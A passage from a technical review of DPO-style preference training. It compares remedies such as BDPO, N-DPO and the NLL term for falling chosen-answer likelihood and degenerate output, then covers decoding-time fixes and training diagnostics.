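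With f at 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text. The formula suggests why. If both answers lose 100 in log probability, or half a unit per token over 200 tokens, the standard DPO loss stays at 0.693 because the margin hasn't changed. With a beta of 0.1, the loss rises to 0.974 when f is 0.95 and falls to 0.474 when f is 1.05. An f above 1 therefore rewards the model for making both answers less likely, with no limit. This fits the result of Lai and colleagues, whose model repeated itself most when they weakened only the upward push on shared tokens.

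Bounded-DPO (BDPO), the method that *Rethinking DPO* proposes, limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected answer. It replaces π(y⁻) in the loss with a mixture of the current and the reference probability:

mix = λ · π(y⁻) + (1 − λ) · ref(y⁻)

With λ at 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability. Driving the rejected answer's probability to zero therefore adds at most log 2, about 0.69, to the quantity that training increases. Beyond that point, the model can lower the loss only by making the chosen answer more likely. Policy A's loss is 0.740, higher than the reference's, and policy B's is 0.637.

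BDPO's downward push on the rejected answer also fades early. Once the answer's total log probability has fallen by 5, the push is less than 1% as strong as DPO's would be at the same gradient weight. The squeezing effect is worst when training keeps pushing down an answer that is already unlikely, so fading early should help. The drawback is that the model learns less about what to avoid.

BDPO guarantees that the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability, provided the loss on that pair never rises during training. Real training may not meet this condition, because a step that lowers the loss on one pair may raise it on another.

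On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, BDPO scored highest among the methods tested:

| Model | DPO | DPO with NLL | DPOP | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 |

With one run per setting and so few prompts, gaps of one or two points could be due to chance. None of the methods adds noticeable computing time. Training the smaller model on UltraFeedback took between 6 hours 10 minutes and 6 hours 12 minutes with each of the four.

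Ren and Sutherland's step of SFT on both answers leaves the loss as it is and makes the rejected answers likelier before DPO begins. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren gives the win rate against the standard recipe at several points in DPO:

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

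The first row shows that the model starts out slightly worse because it has imitated rejected answers. After two epochs, already longer than many DPO runs, the two judges disagree on whether the step has helped. Ren also warns that the step is unsafe if the rejected answers contain harmful material, because DPO may not fully undo what the model learned in SFT. The same warning would apply to rejected answers with broken JSON. He suggests SFT on a varied set of good answers instead, or cutting the sensitive parts out of the rejected ones.

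### Holding the total steady

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, propose a partial substitute for the term Z that cancels out of the DPO loss. They ask that the two answers in a pair should together keep the probability they had at the start. Their method, N-DPO, adds this penalty:

λ · ( log [ (p⁺ + p⁻) / (r⁺ + r⁻) ] )²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the length-normalised probabilities of the two answers under the model (the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities), and r⁺ and r⁻ are the same under the reference. The method also length-normalises the DPO part of the loss. If every answer in the toy example is a single token, the penalty is 4.43λ for policy A, 0.0003λ for B and 0.24λ for C. Unlike the NLL term, the penalty doesn't keep raising the chosen answer's probability once the total is right.

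Plain DPO changed the log probability of most tokens by less than 2.5 in either direction when applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the token that fell most in each answer typically lost about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. A few tokens therefore account for much of the fall in a chosen answer's probability. Im and colleagues think this is why DPO can improve a model's writing while the chosen answers become less likely.

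N-DPO mostly reduces these extreme falls and leaves the other tokens much as DPO would. Its gradient on each token is inversely proportional to the token's probability, so when the total has dropped, the penalty acts most strongly on the least likely tokens. The effect on degenerate text would depend heavily on which tokens these are, because making one rare adjective 22,000 times less likely does no harm, but doing the same to an end-of-sequence token or a closing bracket could ruin the answer.

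The older remedies do worse in this comparison. The table shows the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge, and the average change in score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct: win rate | Tests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: win rate | Tests | OLMo-7B-SFT: win rate | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
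| None | 18.2% | – | 18.8% | – | 4.5% | – |
| DPO | 23.7% | −2.8 | 21.7% | −3.3 | 9.0% | −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | −1.0 | 25.0% | +3.0 | 9.9% | +0.7 |
| DPO with NLL | 20.1% | +3.9 | 4.1% | +0.5 | 2.7% | −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2% | +0.8 | 15.9% | +1.4 | 4.4% | +1.3 |

On Llama, the NLL term cut the win rate to less than a quarter of its level before preference training. DPOP never improved on the model before preference training by more than 0.1 points. The N-DPO team tuned these rival methods itself, and another NLL weight might have done better. The team also claims in its abstract that N-DPO achieved a relative gain of over 20% on Llama, but the win rates in the table work out to 15%.

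N-DPO adds another setting to tune, and the same penalty did not help in every case. When the team added the penalty to SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, OLMo's win rate rose from 5.2% to 8.7%, but its average test score ended 4.8 points below the starting model's.

### A likelier chosen answer is not always a better model

The NLL term and DPOP are both based on the assumption that a fall in the chosen answer's probability is bad. Shi, Land and colleagues tested that assumption in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models on UltraFeedback and on a private set of over 100,000 pairs, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops training on a pair once its margin is large enough. For each loss, they tried six values of its main setting. During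 training, they repeatedly measured the log probability of held-out chosen and rejected answers, and had the model answer 433 prompts. A reward model then estimated how likely each answer was to beat one from GPT-3.5-Turbo or another leading model.

Answer quality was highest at checkpoints where the chosen answer's log probability was in the middle of its range, not where the chosen answers were most likely and the rejected ones least likely. A curve with a single bend fitted the relationship between quality and log probability with errors about a quarter smaller than a straight line's. The widest margins between chosen and rejected answers often came with worse output, especially after 1,000 steps of DPO or IPO. Answer length doesn't explain this, because it had no significant correlation with the chosen answer's log probability.

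This part of the evidence is a correlation across many runs, since changing beta changes several things at once. In a second experiment, which is closer to a direct test, Shi and colleagues added an NLL term to DPO at four weights and three values of beta. The term had little effect on quality when it barely changed the chosen answer's log probability, and when it did change it, too high a log probability could still make the model worse.

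A small fall in the probability of the chosen answers may free the model to use other good wordings. Models that assigned these answers a lower probability wrote more varied text, while models that assigned them a higher one scored better on two tests of factual recall. A developer who wants facts reproduced exactly may therefore have good reason to keep that probability high.

A fall can also go too far, and the study identifies two signs of this, both from the ten likeliest next tokens at each step. The first is a reversal in their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. An invented example with three tokens shows the pattern. The first is the token from the chosen answer:

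| | Chosen token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 bits |
| After a moderate fall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.56 bits |
| After a large fall | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 bits |

Entropy rises as the probabilities of the alternatives approach that of the chosen token, then falls when one of them becomes dominant. In the DPO and IPO runs, quality often began to decline when entropy started to fall. The late drop in entropy also resembles the peaking that Ren and Sutherland measured.

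The second sign appeared with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising but the ten most likely tokens lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary. If their combined probability falls from 0.99 to 0.97, a 200-token answer sampled from the full vocabulary will contain about six tokens from outside the top ten instead of two. Shi and colleagues, citing Marchisio and colleagues, link this shift to language switching but do not count the switches. They suggest stopping training when entropy drops below a threshold, or adjusting the NLL weight during training.

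With the remedies above, the chosen answer's probability is therefore something to tune rather than maximise. Razin and colleagues saw much the same with refusals, which improved most in a run where the chosen answers still became far less likely. The objection is weaker where exact form matters, since a closing bracket, for example, has no good substitute. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron added the NLL term partly to preserve formatting. Average quality is also a poor measure of rare failures. If 2% of a model's answers are endless loops, they can lower its win rate by at most two percentage points, which other improvements could easily hide.

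### What happened to the text itself

Most of these results are benchmark scores or quality judgements, which are weak evidence of how often a model loops. *Rethinking DPO* comes closest to a side-by-side test. In an extreme run, it trained Qwen 0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and then asked each model to solve X² + 3 = 12.

| Training | Answer | KL divergence from the reference |
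|---|---|---|
| SFT only | began sensibly, then looped | – |
| DPO | repeated one equation | 372 |
| DPO with NLL | repeated a string of fractions | 347 |
| DPOP | readable, but gave 0.8 | 240 |
| BDPO | readable, and reached 3 or −3 after a slip in the working | 177 |

The NLL term made the chosen answers almost certain in this run but did not prevent the loop. However, this result comes from a single prompt after excessively long training, and the model already looped on that prompt before DPO.

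Ren looked for repetition by reading answers to validation prompts. He found degenerate answers from both recipes, including one that thanked the user over and over. He judged that SFT on both answers reduced the problem "to some extent", but gave no count. With DPO-Shift, a factor of 1.05 caused a collapse into unreadable text, but this doesn't show whether a factor of 0.95 prevents one. Im and colleagues evaluated N-DPO on win rates, test scores and its accuracy in ranking answers.

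IFEval tests structured output more closely than the other benchmarks do, since some of its instructions concern format, but its total score doesn't distinguish broken syntax from a missed word limit. The evidence for the token-level methods is better, because Lai and colleagues counted repeats before and after they masked shared tokens, and Choo and colleagues counted words in the wrong language. Developers who choose an NLL weight or a shift factor to prevent loops will have to count the loops themselves.

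### Containing the symptom during generation

Some tools change only how the software picks each token. They take effect immediately and need no training, but they don't change the model's probabilities.

A repetition penalty lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared. A common version divides positive logits by a factor such as 1.2 and multiplies negative ones by the same factor. Suppose a looping model can choose only between a repeated token with a logit of 10 and a new token with a logit of 6. The penalty lowers the chance of another repeat from 98.2% to 91.2%. At that rate, the loop would probably end within about ten tokens.

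The same repetition penalty used to stop loops can also break structured output such as JSON, which has to repeat its quotation marks, commas and field names. Suppose a quotation mark has a logit of 12 and a probability of 0.999 against one competitor that has not appeared yet. Dividing the logit by 1.2 lowers the probability to 0.993. An answer with 200 such tokens would then be valid 23% of the time instead of 82%.

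Grammar-constrained decoding, the token-blocking described earlier for JSON, can lead the model into unusual text. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to an illegal token and 0.01 to a legal one, the software picks the legal one. The output parses, but the model then has to continue from text it was very unlikely to produce. The language gate is the equivalent tool for multilingual text.

Beam search removed the loops from Wang and colleagues' code model without retraining, but it requires computing several candidate texts at once. This kind of fix during generation makes most sense for a model that is already in use or that somebody else trained. During development, it should be off whenever the team measures failure rates.

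### What to log during training

Standard DPO logs record the loss, the margin and the preference accuracy, which are all identical for policies A and B. A developer would learn more from the quantities below. Measuring the first four takes only a fixed set of held-out pairs, while the rest require sampled answers.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of chosen and rejected answers, separately | Both fall while the margin grows | Common in DPO runs, and not proof of harm |
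| Largest fall of any one token in each chosen answer | A few tokens fall far more than the others | Im and colleagues |
| End-of-sequence probability at the end of a reference answer, and in the middle of it | Lower at the end, or higher in the middle | Lai and colleagues, for the first |
| Entropy and total probability of the ten likeliest tokens | Entropy turns down after rising, or the total shrinks | Shi and colleagues |
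| Four-gram repetition, and share of answers at the length limit | Above the SFT model's rate | Lai and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues |
| Share of answers in the right language, by line and by word | Below the SFT model's rate | Marchisio and colleagues |
| Share of structured outputs that parse, with no tokens blocked | Below the SFT model's rate | Inference from how errors multiply |

An average over tokens can hide an outlier. If one token in a 200-token answer loses 10 in log probability, the average falls by only 0.05, so the value in the second row needs to be logged separately.

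The sampled answers should come from the same prompts at every checkpoint, including some that require JSON output and some in each supported language. Sampling at temperature zero as well as at the temperature users will get is worthwhile, because the model is least likely to escape a loop at zero. The SFT model needs the same test first, since it may already loop.

Rare failures take many samples to find. If a model breaks down in 1% of its answers, a test of 100 prompts will show no failures more than a third of the time, and a test of 300 prompts about 5% of the time. The checks also need to be frequent, because a model can collapse quickly. In one of Li and colleagues' runs with a per-token ranking loss, the model collapsed at step 250, so a test at the end of the epoch would have detected the collapse but not identified the last good checkpoint.
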